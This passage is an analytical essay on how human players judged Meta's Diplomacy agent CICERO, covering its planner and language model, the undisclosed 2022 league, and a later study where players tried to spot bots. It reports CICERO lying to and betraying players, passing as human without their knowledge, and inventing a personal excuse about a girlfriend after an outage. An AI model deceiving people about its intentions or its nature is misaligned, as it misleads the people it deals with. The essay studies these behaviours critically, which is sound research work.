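# How human players judged CICERO's persuasion, cooperation and humanlikeness in Diplomacy

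## Diplomacy, CICERO and four different social skills

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. The game has no dice, and players spend most of it talking. Each player runs one of seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey), negotiates in private with the other six, and then writes down moves that everyone reveals at once.

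CICERO is an AI agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy with people in ordinary English and announced in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents in an online league, and that nobody remarked during a game that it was a bot. Later studies tested CICERO with people who knew about it and examined more closely what its messages achieved. How socially skilled it appears depends a good deal on which social skill one considers.

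### How the game works

The map has 75 regions, including 34 supply centers, which count toward the score. A player may keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each center held, so holding centers also helps a player capture more. Russia starts with four centers, every other player starts with three, and the remaining twelve are unowned. A player who holds 18 wins outright, but this is uncommon. Most games end in an agreed draw or at a fixed date, and the organizers then need a rule for dividing the points. In CICERO's league, play stopped at the end of the game-year 1908. What players said did not directly affect their scores. Each player's share of the points was proportional to the square of the number of centers they held, so ten centers earned four times as much as five.

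Each game-year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and centers change hands only after Fall. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players begin each turn by talking, for half an hour on the first turn and fifteen minutes on each later one. The online "blitz" games in which people have faced CICERO allow only five or ten minutes. Players may promise, threaten, gossip or lie, and no agreement is binding, even a signed one. Each player then secretly gives every unit one order: hold, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, for a fleet at sea, carry an army across the water. Because all orders take effect together, players must decide whether to keep their promises before they can see whether their allies have kept theirs.

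Players call this version, which allows free private conversation, full-press Diplomacy. No-press Diplomacy has the same map and orders but no messages.

Talk matters because of the way combat works. All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a region, so when one lone unit attacks another, both stay where they are. A unit can give up its own move to support another unit, including one that belongs to a different player. This adds one to the other unit's strength, which is enough to beat a lone defender. The support has no effect unless it names the exact move that the other unit makes, and an enemy can usually cancel it by attacking the supporting unit. With three units at the start and rivals on several sides, a player rarely has enough support of their own to advance against a defended region, and has to get the rest from other players who also want to win.

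### An offer of support in Sweden

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) explains its measurements using an exchange between England and Germany. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the stretch of sea between Norway and Denmark. England writes that Germany can steal St. Petersburg from Russia if it gets into Sweden, and adds, "I will support you there." Germany agrees.

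Suppose a Russian fleet in Sweden holds its position. It is a Fall turn, so whoever occupies Sweden when the turn ends owns the supply center there. The two players now have several options.

| England's fleet in Norway | Germany's fleet in the Skagerrak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the move from the Skagerrak to Sweden | Moves to Sweden | Two against one: Germany takes Sweden, and the Russian fleet must retreat or disband |
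| Holds | Moves to Sweden | One against one: nothing moves, and Germany has attacked Russia for no gain |
| Supports the move from the Skagerrak to Sweden | Moves to Norway, with support from a second German fleet in the North Sea | England's support matches no actual move and is void; Germany drives the English fleet out of Norway |
| Supports the move from the Skagerrak to Sweden | Moves to Denmark | The support is void again; Sweden stays Russian, and England has wasted a turn |

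If both keep their word, Germany gains a center and Russia loses one. England gains no center, but Russia is weaker and Germany owes England a favor. If only England breaks its word, Germany's move fails and Russia knows that Germany attacked. England can then write to Russia and claim credit for staying out of the attack.

In the Denmark case, the orders don't show whether Germany meant to deceive England. Germany may have lied from the start, or France may have threatened Denmark at the last minute, and Germany rushed home and forgot to tell England. Germany's orders would be identical either way. Both count as a broken commitment, which here means a move that a player promised in a message and did not make, whether or not the player meant to deceive.

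### CICERO in outline

CICERO writes its messages with a language model that has 2.7 billion parameters. Bakhtin and colleagues took a model already trained on internet text and trained it further on 40,408 human games from webDiplomacy.net, which contained nearly 13 million messages. It learned to predict what a person would write next, given the conversation so far, the board and the recent orders. On its own, such a model can only imitate, so it may write a natural-sounding proposal for a terrible or illegal move.

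A separate planner chooses the moves. It has to guess what the other six players will do, and it does so by assuming that each of them wants a good result but also tends to play the way people usually play. Formally, player *i* looks for the policy (a probability for each possible set of orders) that maximises

$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

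where $\pi_i$ is that player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, and $u_i$ is the expected value of the resulting position. The term $\tau_i$ is an "anchor": a forecast, learned from human games, of what a person would do on this board after this conversation. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the policy strays from the anchor, and $\lambda$ sets the price of straying. With a large $\lambda$ the planner expects habit, and with a small one it expects calculation.

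Conversation influences CICERO's planning through the anchor. If Germany writes that it will move to Sweden, that move becomes more likely in the forecast, though the planner can still discount it if it would be plainly bad for Germany. CICERO has no separate lie detector for the messages it receives during play. It then picks its own orders as the best reply to its forecasts, with a much smaller $\lambda$, so conversation affects what it expects from others more than what it does itself.

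The intent connects the planner to the language model. It is a set of planned moves, for CICERO and for the player it is addressing, on which CICERO conditions a message. CICERO's half is the moves it currently plans to make, and the other half is a plausible move for the other player that also suits CICERO. If CICERO is England and the intent pairs an English support order with a German move to Sweden, the model will tend to write something like the offer above.

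CICERO's messages usually matched its plan. Expert players judged unfiltered messages from 126 game situations and found that 93% were consistent with the plan when the model was given intents, compared with 83% when it saw the board but had no intents. They rated only 37% of the messages written with intents as notably high in quality by the standard of an average human player. These experts were co-authors of the paper, but they did not know which version had written which message.

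CICERO recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest one. This bears on its honesty, because an offer that matched its plan in the second minute may not match its orders in the fifth.

Finally, CICERO filters its draft messages before sending them to other players. In its tournament games, a set of 16 classifiers designed to catch nonsense rejected 53% of the drafts. Further checks removed drafts that contradicted the intent, gave away too much to an opponent or contained abuse. One list blocked about a hundred words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", because the model tended to invent facts about its personal life and the website. The other players therefore judged only the messages that passed the filters. The missing small talk probably helped CICERO pass as a person, although Bakhtin and colleagues made the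 list to stop errors. The filters and the planner work turn by turn, and neither contains a model of how a message might affect a relationship over a whole game.

### Passing, persuading, cooperating and being honest

Public descriptions of CICERO have praised it for different things. Meta AI's introduction to the agent reports its league score and also credits it with "patience, focus and empathy" and with the use of honesty. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected other verdicts from 2022, including the Washington Post's description of the model as "adept at negotiation and trickery" and Forbes's statement that it could pass as a human player. Bakhtin and colleagues described its dialogue as largely honest and helpful to the player it was addressing. These are different claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. A player could, for example, be honest in some messages and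 use trickery in others. Putting CICERO in England's place in the Sweden example makes it easier to examine each claim separately.

**Humanlikeness** is whether the other players take CICERO for a person. If Germany reads the offer of support, notices nothing odd, sends a friendly reply and then moves to the North Sea as it had already planned, CICERO has passed as human but has not influenced Germany's move. Whether it passes also depends on whether Germany has reason to suspect a bot, so it matters a great deal whether the organisers told players that one might be at the table. Games with this warning are called disclosed play, and games without it undisclosed play.

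**Persuasion** means changing what somebody else does. Measuring it requires knowing what a player would have done otherwise, which the final orders alone don't show. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore had players enter their initial orders, the moves they planned before the turn's conversation started. Persuasion succeeds when a player makes a move that another player suggested and that was not among the player's initial orders. For example, if Germany first entered a move to the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested it, that counts as a success for England. If Germany had already planned to go to Sweden, it does not count. The definition is sensible, but it misses cases where England keeps a wavering Germany to its original plan, and it gives England full credit even if Germany changed course because of something France said.

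Persuasion does not require passing as human. Germany may be quite sure that England is a bot and still see that two beats one.

**Cooperation** shows more in a player's orders than in their messages. England's support is real help, and it uses up its fleet's turn. England could give it without sending a message, because the rules let a player support a foreign unit without asking, and the unit's owner cannot refuse. Returning favours is harder to observe because it takes more than one turn. Suppose that next year Germany asks England for help in holding Denmark against France, and England's fleet has something slightly better to do. If England refuses, the Sweden deal was a single trade between two players whose interests happened to align. An ally would probably have helped. A player who only makes one-off trades may look cooperative in any one turn but be a poor partner over a whole game.

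**Honesty** is whether a speaker's messages match what the speaker means to do, and **trust** is whether the listener believes them. People often discuss the two together, but either can occur without the other. England may offer support in good faith and then order it, while Germany, which England betrayed two years earlier, stays in the Skagerrak. England was honest but unpersuasive. Or Germany may believe the offer, give up its original plan and order the move to Sweden, while England's fleet holds in Norway. On the definitions above, England then scores a persuasion success and a broken commitment in the same turn, which many strong players would consider good play.

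For a program, "honest" has to mean something narrower than it does for a person, namely that a message matches the program's intent when it wrote it. This is in one way easier to check, because researchers can log CICERO's intents but have to ask people for theirs. They can learn about trust only from the players who receive the messages, for instance by having them mark each one as true or as a lie. A message marked as a lie is a perceived lie, whether or not it was one.

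Having these social skills is not the same as winning. A player with better tactics than everyone else could gain supply centers while sending messages that nobody believes, so a very good league score doesn't show whether a player has any of these skills.

The evidence on these skills comes from several kinds of study. League games in which players aren't told that a bot is taking part can show whether they notice it. Games in which they are told test how well they can identify it. Comparing the orders recorded before and after a conversation shows which moves changed and which promises were broken. Players' marks on messages and their survey answers record whom they felt they could believe and work with. Ablations, which remove one part of a system to measure its contribution, separate what CICERO gains from its moves from what it gains from its messages. Researchers also analyze the negotiation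 text to compare how people and language models bargain, regardless of what happens on the board.

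## The 2022 league, where players were not told

The claim that CICERO can pass for a human Diplomacy player comes from one set of games, which it played in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues told the other players about the bot only when the research was over. CICERO scored well, and hardly anyone voiced a suspicion that it was a bot. The score is much easier to interpret than the lack of voiced suspicion.

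### Forty games and 82 opponents

The league ran on webDiplomacy.net, the site whose old games had supplied CICERO's training data. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took about two hours. Usernames were hidden during games, so players knew their opponents only by country, such as Austria or Turkey. Over about 72 hours of play, CICERO played 40 games against 82 different people and sent 5,277 messages.

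Each opponent saw only a small part of this text. CICERO faced six opponents in each of 40 games, which makes 240 seats, so each opponent received an average of about 22 messages from it per game. A full game has 16 negotiating turns, so this is between one and two messages a turn.

Members of the online Diplomacy community designed the league. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in December 2022, CICERO's team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said the players were a mixture of newcomers and people who had done well in other tournaments, and credited "Markus" with much of the organising. This is very probably Markus Zijlstra, one of the paper's authors, whom Hood (2022) describes as the co-presenter of a video series on Diplomacy. One person in the thread claimed to be a poor player who had done better than CICERO twice and worse once. They thought the range of skill was wide but had seen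 nobody from the very top of the game, and later added that some of the people who had helped with testing and design were "pretty good".

CICERO scored an average of 25.8% of the points in a game, about 1.8 times an equal share of one seventh (14.3%). Its six opponents split the rest, averaging 12.4% each.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) lists the average score of every player in these games. CICERO came tenth of 83. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game with it, and one good game is enough for a high average. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, it came second, behind someone who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Meta's statement that CICERO ranked in the top 10% refers to the participants who played more than once. CICERO was fourth of those 46.

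CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which had 21 participants. Players could enter up to six games, and only their best three counted. This favored people who played often, because their worst games were ignored, and only six participants played five or more. Even so, these are strong results against a mixed field with a short time limit.

### One suspicion, and what a player said later

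Bakhtin and colleagues report that no message sent during a game indicated that a player believed an AI was taking part. After one game, a player wrote in the chat that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead other players in the league to detect CICERO. They conclude from this that CICERO "passed as a human player" for 40 games.

In early press coverage, The Decoder, a technology news site, stayed close to these findings, reporting that the 82 players did not know what CICERO was and that one had voiced a suspicion. Khaleej Times' *How smart are the robots getting*, a reprint of a New York Times article, went further and listed CICERO, under its league username "Franz Broseph", among the bots that had already passed the Turing test "in particular situations".

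The article also quotes one of the opponents, Claes de Graaff, a chemist in the Netherlands with nearly ten years' experience of Diplomacy, who finished fifth in the tournament that CICERO won. He learned several weeks later that the winner was a bot and said he was "flabbergasted". The messages had seemed genuine to him. CICERO had read what he wrote and made plans that helped them both. It had also lied to him and betrayed him, but he said top players often do that, so the betrayal fitted his picture of a good human opponent and did not give the bot away.

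De Graaff's account is better evidence than the other players' silence, because he says he did not realise he was playing an AI. But he is one player, whom a journalist chose to interview, and he was recalling games from weeks before. The Reddit commenter who claimed to have faced CICERO discussed the standard of play but not whether its messages had seemed human.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) report in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that mislead people, that CICERO's servers once failed for ten minutes in the middle of a game. When CICERO came back, a human player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have made the player trust CICERO more by making it seem like a person with a girlfriend.

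The story has a credible source: Park and colleagues credit it to Emily Dinan, who helped build CICERO. They do not identify the game, so it may have been a test rather than part of the league. They also do not report how the player reacted, so the gain in trust is a guess. The reply itself is plausible. Brown and colleagues attribute the language model's tendency to invent a personal life to its training on human games, where players commonly chat about such things, and their list of blocked phrases could only make these inventions rarer. Such an excuse is false, but a human player who had been away for ten minutes might write the same thing.

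### How mistakes could pass unnoticed

CICERO made mistakes that an alert opponent might have caught. Brown and colleagues give an example from a test game in which CICERO played Austria and one of them played Italy. CICERO asked whether Italy could move its unit out of Venice and replace it with one from Apulia, the region to the south. Italy said that this was the plan. Later CICERO wrote that it was "not a fan" of the move to Venice and asked whether Italy was going to hold there. Italy objected that CICERO had suggested the move, offered support for an attack on the Aegean Sea, and confirmed that Venice would hold. CICERO replied that all was well in that case and accepted the support.

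This kind of slip is likely because CICERO replans after every message, so a draft can match the latest plan and still contradict what CICERO wrote two minutes earlier. Some of its filters had access to the earlier messages but did not catch this contradiction.

Brown and colleagues also give figures that can be used to estimate how often CICERO made a different error, sending a message that contradicted its own plan. In five games between people and an early version of the agent, annotators found 20 such messages among 1,013. The filter the researchers then set up caught 65% of them. If the same rates held in the league, where CICERO sent about 132 messages a game, roughly one contradiction per game would have reached an opponent. One odd message in a game, sent to one of six people, is easy to miss. The estimate is rough because the early version may have been better or worse than the final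 one.

Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that the mistakes raised no alarm because players were short of time and people sometimes make similar mistakes. Both explanations are plausible. A player who divided a five-minute turn equally among six opponents would have 50 seconds for each, less the time needed to work out and enter orders. At that speed, a muddled message about Venice looks like a mistake by someone confusing six conversations. The researchers add that games with longer negotiation would be a harder test because players go into more detail. According to the New York Times article, de Graaff "might well have realized it was a bot" if the rounds had been a little longer.

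The short turns may have helped CICERO to win as well as to pass as human. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* that a program can give detailed answers to six opponents at once, which no human can do, and that it hardly suffers from time pressure. CICERO could hold six conversations at once, because Brown and colleagues gave each its own machine, but time pressure affected it more than Mowshowitz suggested. It needed 10 to 30 seconds to write a message, and new messages from other players interrupted it so often that, without a fix, it might never have finished one. The researchers had to let each conversation continue without waiting for news from the others, so CICERO's messages were sometimes slightly out of date.

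Brown and colleagues worried that unnatural message timing could also expose CICERO. They trained a model on human games to decide whether to write to a player and how long to wait first. It often sent messages too late for anyone to answer, because the training data did not record when turns began and ended. In the league, they used it only to decide whether to write. CICERO then waited 15 seconds, or longer if it needed more time to redo its planning and writing.

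The researchers also improved CICERO's first impressions by inserting two sample messages by Diplomacy experts into its record of the conversation before it wrote its first message of a game. The model picked up the experts' style, and in a blind comparison of 121 pairs, judges preferred the openings written this way in 73% of cases. A rule against very short messages kept CICERO from falling into a series of dull replies. Any opponents who judged CICERO were therefore judging a system that its designers had tuned closely to this setting.

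### Why Meta did not tell the players

Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players about CICERO. They wanted to see how well it could pass as human in a "blind" setting, and they expected that telling players would make it harder to test its play fairly, because players would try to identify the bot and then be biased for or against working with it.

In the researchers' earlier experiments with no-press Diplomacy, a number of players said they had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. They often failed because, without messages, they had only the moves to go by. Two neighbours can usually overpower a third in Diplomacy, so a bot that everyone wanted to attack would do badly however well it played, and its score would mostly measure how people feel about bots.

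This is a good argument for hiding the bot if the aim is to measure its strength against people who treat it like any other player. It also limits what the league score can predict. Mowshowitz counted the hidden identity among CICERO's advantages because people hesitate to betray a human player, who may spend the rest of the game getting even. A bot that goes back to pursuing its own interests after a betrayal is a safer target, provided that others know it is a bot. In the league, CICERO was protected by the expectation that a human would retaliate, without having to retaliate itself, and it would lose some of that protection in a game where everybody knew it was a bot.

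The players had received only a general notice. webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that they can play against AI agents in certain game modes. The commentary *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022) mentions this warning and the researchers' deliberate choice not to alert players further. The notice is weak as a form of consent, because someone who reads that certain modes include bots could reasonably conclude that a league of human players does not.

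When the experiments ended, Brown and colleagues told all the participants about the bot, asked for consent to publish their conversations, and gave them ways to get in touch. By then it was too late for participants to choose whether to play with a bot, and some had lost a few evenings and a place in a tournament. These harms are small, and researchers who mislead participants for good reason commonly explain themselves afterwards, as these did. They might instead have obtained real consent by asking people, when they joined the league, to accept that a bot could appear in some games during the season. However, the no-press experiments suggest that some players would then have tried to identify the bot.

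The authors do not defend hidden bots in general. They discuss how others might misuse a system like CICERO to manipulate people, and mention laws that require bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings. They call for more work on such safeguards before anyone deploys the technology in the real world.

### What the silence can show

One of the two stated purposes of not telling players about CICERO was to let it pass as human, but Bakhtin and colleagues report no survey asking players whether an opponent had seemed like a bot. Their evidence is that players did not raise the matter themselves, but players might have kept quiet for reasons other than being fooled.

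The simplest explanation is that players never wondered whether one of their opponents was a machine. People who join a human league have little reason to, and in 2022 they had less reason than they would have now. They would have been far more likely to attribute a strange message to a tired player, a beginner or someone writing in a second language than to a bot.

Even a player who suspected that another player was a bot had little to gain by saying so to them. If Germany suspected England but needed England's fleet that turn, an accusation might offend a human and would not improve a bot's offer. Germany might do better to warn France, as the hunt for bots in the no-press games suggests. But CICERO could read only its own conversations, so if the researchers searched only those, they would have missed a warning between two human players.

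A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the share of opponents who suspected CICERO at some point, and $r$ the chance that a suspicious player wrote so where the researchers could see it. The share $s$ who voiced a suspicion should then be about

$$s = q \times r$$

In the league $s$ was 1 in 82, or about 1.2%. If half of the suspicious players spoke up, about two people suspected anything. If one in twenty spoke up, about 20 people were suspicious, a quarter of the field. The league results give no basis for choosing between these values of $r$, and even if $r$ were known, an estimate from a single case would be unreliable.

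The number of games gave players less chance to notice CICERO's habits than it seems to. Thirty-seven of the 82 opponents met CICERO only once. Another 18 met it five times or more and filled 129 of the 240 seats, so they had the best chance to notice a pattern. But they could not see usernames during play, and CICERO seems to have used more than one account, since Bakhtin and colleagues write of "one of" its accounts. A regular player could have seen the same odd habit in five games without knowing that it belonged to the same opponent. Players also could not see some differences from a single seat. For example, the order records show that CICERO coordinated its support with others less often than human players did.

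The comparison with a Turing test fails here because CICERO's opponents had not been told that a machine was playing. In the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, as Khaleej Times describes it, a judge holds two long text conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and tries to tell which is which. The judge knows from the start that one is a machine, can ask about anything from poetry to arithmetic, and has no other task. CICERO's opponents were trying to win a game and talked mostly about the next set of moves. Turns lasted five minutes, so if a player had asked for a sonnet and received no reply, it would have meant very little.

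One argument for testing people who don't know they are judges is that people told to look for a machine ask trick questions, become suspicious of ordinary mistakes, and may well accuse a human. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work on covert versions of the Turing test. A covert test is also closer to what would happen if somebody quietly entered a bot in an online league. The 2022 games are useful evidence about that situation, since CICERO played for eight weeks and no general alarm followed.

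Even a covert test needs to collect players' judgments at the end. The researchers were going to contact all the participants anyway, so before telling them about CICERO, they could have asked whether any recent opponent had seemed like a bot, and which one. The answers would have shown how many people suspected CICERO and how many wrongly suspected a human. The first number is hard to interpret without the second. In the later games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran, players knew that bots were present, so they had a reason to look for them from the first turn.

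## Games in which players knew that bots were present

Wongkamjan and colleagues told players before each game that they would play against a bot, then asked them during the game which opponents they thought were bots. The researchers conclude that people "can reliably (but not perfectly) identify the bot", which is nearly the opposite of the league's result. Their study provides much better evidence on this question than the league because it collected a guess from every player. But the published score is weak support for "reliably", since a player who guessed that every opponent was a bot would have scored about as well.

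### Twenty-four games with several bots in each

Each game had two, three or four human players, and CICERO filled the other seats, so a person always faced at least three copies of it. The 24 games had 69 human seats and 99 CICERO seats in total. Some people played more than once, so fewer than 69 individuals took part. The researchers recruited them from Diplomacy communities on Discord and Reddit and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They did not collect demographic information. People played France 14 times but England only five times.

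Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league, and a game typically ended after fourteen of them, or seven game-years.

Players had more to do in those ten minutes than league players did. Before each turn's conversation, they entered their initial orders. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each one they received as true or a lie. They also recorded whether they thought each opposing power was a person or a bot. CICERO's logged intents served as its initial orders. The study's measures of persuasion and broken promises come from these records.

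The games produced 27,665 messages, 20,270 from CICERO and 7,395 from people. The average human player sent about 107 messages and received about 134, and so had about 17 to mark each turn while also playing the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that the early turns may have overwhelmed inexperienced players and suggest trying fifteen-minute turns. A player who is behind with the messages also has little attention left for guessing who wrote them.

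### What the identification score measures

The study's average F-score was 0.58 by the end of the first movement turn and rose through the game to a final 0.81. People playing against CICERO for the first time finished at 0.77, and those who had played against it before scored higher.

An F-score combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of a player's accusations that are right, and recall, $R$, is the share of the bots that the player finds. The score is their harmonic mean:

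$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In a game with three people and four bots, each person faces two human opponents and four bots. If a player accuses three opponents of being bots and is right about two, precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and the F-score is 0.57. A player who accuses all four bots and nobody else scores 1.

A player who can't tell bots from humans and calls everyone a bot would be right in four of six accusations, for a precision of 4/6. That player would also identify every bot, for a recall of 1, so the F-score would be 0.80.

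The same arithmetic gives the score for any number of accusations in this three-person game:

| Opponents accused | Average F-score if chosen at random | F-score if chosen as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Players who guess at random score higher when they label more opponents as bots, because most opponents are bots and the formula gives no credit for correctly identifying a human.

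Not every game had three people. Accusing everyone else of being a bot scores 0.91 in a game with two people and 0.67 in a game with four. The paper doesn't report how many games had each number of people, but the 24 games had 69 human seats in total, which limits the possible mixes. In every possible mix, accusing everyone would have scored between 0.76 and 0.80 when averaged over players, or 0.80 to 0.81 when averaged over games. The players' actual average at the end was 0.81, and the first-timers' was 0.77. Gaps of one or two hundredths mean very little with so few players, some of them counted more than once.

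These results do not show that the players were guessing, because someone good at spotting bots could also have a final F-score of 0.81. In games with three human players, a player who accused three-quarters of the bots and one in five of the humans would score almost exactly that. The F-score would not distinguish this player from one who accused everybody, despite their very different abilities. The share of human opponents wrongly accused would, but Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report it, although they collected the guesses needed to calculate it.

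### Two details that change the baseline

All of this assumes that the score treats CICERO as the positive class, meaning that it measures how well players identified bots. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not give their formula, but this reading is much more likely because the caption to their graph refers to "correctly identifying other players as Cicero".

If the score counted humans found instead, 0.81 would be strong evidence that players could tell humans from bots, and "reliably" would be a fair word. A player with no information could do no better than to call everyone human, which would score 0.50 in a three-person game and about the same over the whole study. Calling everyone a bot would score zero because it would find no humans.

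How to interpret the scores also depends on whether players knew how many bots to look for. The paper says only that the researchers told them beforehand that there was a computer in the game. A player who knew that exactly four opponents were bots would have no reason to accuse all six. Picking four at random would score 0.67 on average in a three-person game, and between 0.63 and 0.68 over the study. An average of 0.81 would then show a real but modest ability to identify bots, since it would mean finding a little over three of the four, compared with 2.7 by chance.

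If players did not know how many bots there were, some may have expected only one, since "a computer" naturally suggests a single bot. A player who looked for one bot and correctly identified it would score only 0.40. Low early scores could therefore be due to caution as easily as to confusion.

### Why the score rose during the game

A player who accused everyone would score the same on the first turn as on the last. The score rose from 0.58 to 0.81, so the players can't all have been accusing everyone from the start.

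The obvious explanation is that players learned to recognize CICERO. It sent each human player about 25 to 27 messages per game, while another person sent 15 to 17. It also played very well, and a power that keeps growing without blunders looks suspicious after a few game years. Several copies played in the same game, so players could compare them. One oddly worded offer might come from an eccentric human, but the same habits in four neighbors are harder to explain that way. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), a University of Southern California article, quotes Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, on another possible clue. "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage," he said, adding that CICERO repeats things Diplomacy players have said before and that these do not reflect what it is doing. This is May's impression, and the study does not report which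 signs players relied on.

But the score could also have risen because players became more willing to accuse opponents of being bots, even if they got no better at telling bots from people. In a game with three humans, a player who starts by naming three opponents at random and ends by naming all six would go from 0.57 to 0.80, close to the published figures. Accusing more opponents is sensible for a player who realizes halfway through that most of the others are bots, but it doesn't require knowing which ones are.

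Eliminations may also have helped. People tended to lose ground to CICERO, and those who played Austria or Turkey finished with about one supply center on average, so some had probably been eliminated. If the score covered only the powers still on the board, the proportion of bots among the scored powers grew as the game went on. In a three-person game where one person has been eliminated, each of the other two faces four bots and one human, and accusing all five of being bots scores 0.89.

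First-time players averaged 0.77 and all players together averaged 0.81, so returning players must have averaged above 0.81. That is higher than the average score a player would get by accusing everyone of being a bot, and it is the best evidence in the identification scores that some people could tell bots from humans. But this result is also ambiguous, because returning players may have remembered either how CICERO writes or that it filled most of the seats.

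The players' behavior is stronger evidence. They marked a larger share of their messages to CICERO as lies than of their messages to other people, and they also marked more of CICERO's messages to them as lies. It is hard to see why they would treat CICERO and people differently if they had no idea which was which. Lee writes that people lied more to CICERO once they had recognized it as an AI. The published totals don't establish that order of events, because messages are grouped by who the recipient really was and not by what the sender believed at the time. Grouping the lies by the sender's latest guess about the recipient would test Lee's claim directly.

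Players were not very sure that they could identify the AIs. In a survey with 42 responses, 12 agreed that they were able to identify all the AIs, 14 disagreed and 16 chose the middle of the scale. Because the statement was about all the AIs, a player who reliably identified three out of four could still have disagreed.

Warned players could probably tell CICERO from a person to some degree, and experienced ones could probably do it fairly well. We can only guess how well until someone publishes how often players wrongly accused humans of being bots.

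### How the two sets of games differ

The two studies differed in many ways besides the warning, so the warning alone may not explain why CICERO passed as human in 2022 but failed when players knew that bots were present.

| | The 2022 league | The 24-game study |
|---|---|---|
| What the organizers told players | Nothing about a bot in these games; the website carried a general notice | That they would be playing against a bot |
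| CICERO's seats in each game | One of seven | Three to five of seven |
| What the public knew of CICERO | Meta had not yet announced it | Meta had announced it and released its code |
| Negotiation time per turn | Five minutes | Ten minutes |
| How researchers learned of suspicions | A player had to bring the matter up | Players gave a guess about every opponent |
| Extra tasks for players | None | Entering initial orders and marking messages |
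| Participants | People who had joined a league | Paid volunteers from Diplomacy forums |

Asking the question may be the most important of these differences, because it brings out doubts that league players had little reason to voice. Players in the two studies may therefore have differed less in what they believed than in what they wrote down.

Wongkamjan and colleagues give a different account, writing that the league's researchers asked players afterward whether any opponent had been a computer. Bakhtin and colleagues report no answers to such a question in their article. If Bakhtin's team has answers, they would be well worth publishing because they would allow a much fairer comparison.

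The warning surely affected how people played. Brown and colleagues had not told their players about the bot, partly because they expected warned players to look for it and then favor or shun it. Players in these games almost certainly did look for bots, because the researchers asked them to. Whether they then favored or shunned CICERO is hard to judge, because only two to four of the seven players were human, which left few people to gang up on anyone. CICERO still won 20 of the 24 games.

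The number of bots in a game has a large effect on the F-score, regardless of what the players thought or did. In a league game, only one of a player's six opponents was a bot, so accusing all six would have given a precision of 1/6 and an F-score of 0.29. Accusing every opponent in a game with three humans in the later study would have given 0.80. The figure of 0.81 therefore does not apply to a league with a single hidden bot, where a player has to pick one opponent out of six and has no second copy of the bot for comparison.

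The later study fell some way short of the slower, harder test that Bakhtin and colleagues had suggested. Its turns were longer, but players spent part of the extra time filling in forms, and CICERO did not send each player many more messages than its league average of about 22. The score after one ten-minute turn was only 0.58, so even with a longer turn and a warning, players did not reliably spot CICERO straight away. Longer turns may well make CICERO easier to spot, but these games can't show by how much.

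The effect of public knowledge about CICERO is harder to judge. By the time of the study, anyone who spent time on Diplomacy forums had probably heard of CICERO, and some may have read its published games. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that CICERO "can no longer pass as human" once people are aware that such agents may exist. This conclusion goes further than their experiment supports, because their players knew that a bot was in their game and the researchers repeatedly asked them to find it. Someone who joins an ordinary online league today is aware that such agents exist but may never consider whether another player is one.

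A cleaner comparison would put one CICERO in each game, warn the players in half of the games about bots, and ask everyone which opponents, if any, were bots. The question should come at the end, because asking earlier would alert the unwarned players. A few of the warned games should instead have no bot, so that any accusation in them would be false.

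## Whether CICERO changed what people did

A player who has identified CICERO as a bot may still take its advice, so the identification scores don't show whether its messages persuaded players. Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this by comparing players' initial and final orders. People's attempts to persuade another person to make a move succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for CICERO's attempts to persuade a person.

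CICERO changed what people did, but only about half as often per attempt as human players. The reason is much less clear. CICERO's messages may have been less convincing, or people may have discounted them because they suspected a bot.

### Counting a changed move

The study's definition of persuasion success can be written as a formula. If player *i* suggests a move $a$ to player *j*, the score is

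$$\mathrm{Per} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \in A^{j}_{\text{final}} \text{ and } a \notin A^{j}_{\text{intent}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A^{j}_{\text{intent}}$ is *j*'s initial orders and $A^{j}_{\text{final}}$ is *j*'s final orders. The suggested move has to be in the final set and missing from the initial one.

One conversation in the study, between France and Germany, includes the advice "You should probably move Marseilles -> Spain", followed by a thank-you. The paper does not print France's orders for the army in Marseilles, so readers cannot tell from it whether France took the advice.

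| France's initial order for Marseilles | France's final order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Move to Spain | 1: France adopted a move it had not planned |
| Move to Spain | Move to Spain | 0: France was going there anyway |
| Hold | Move to Burgundy | 0: France changed its plan, but not to the suggested move |

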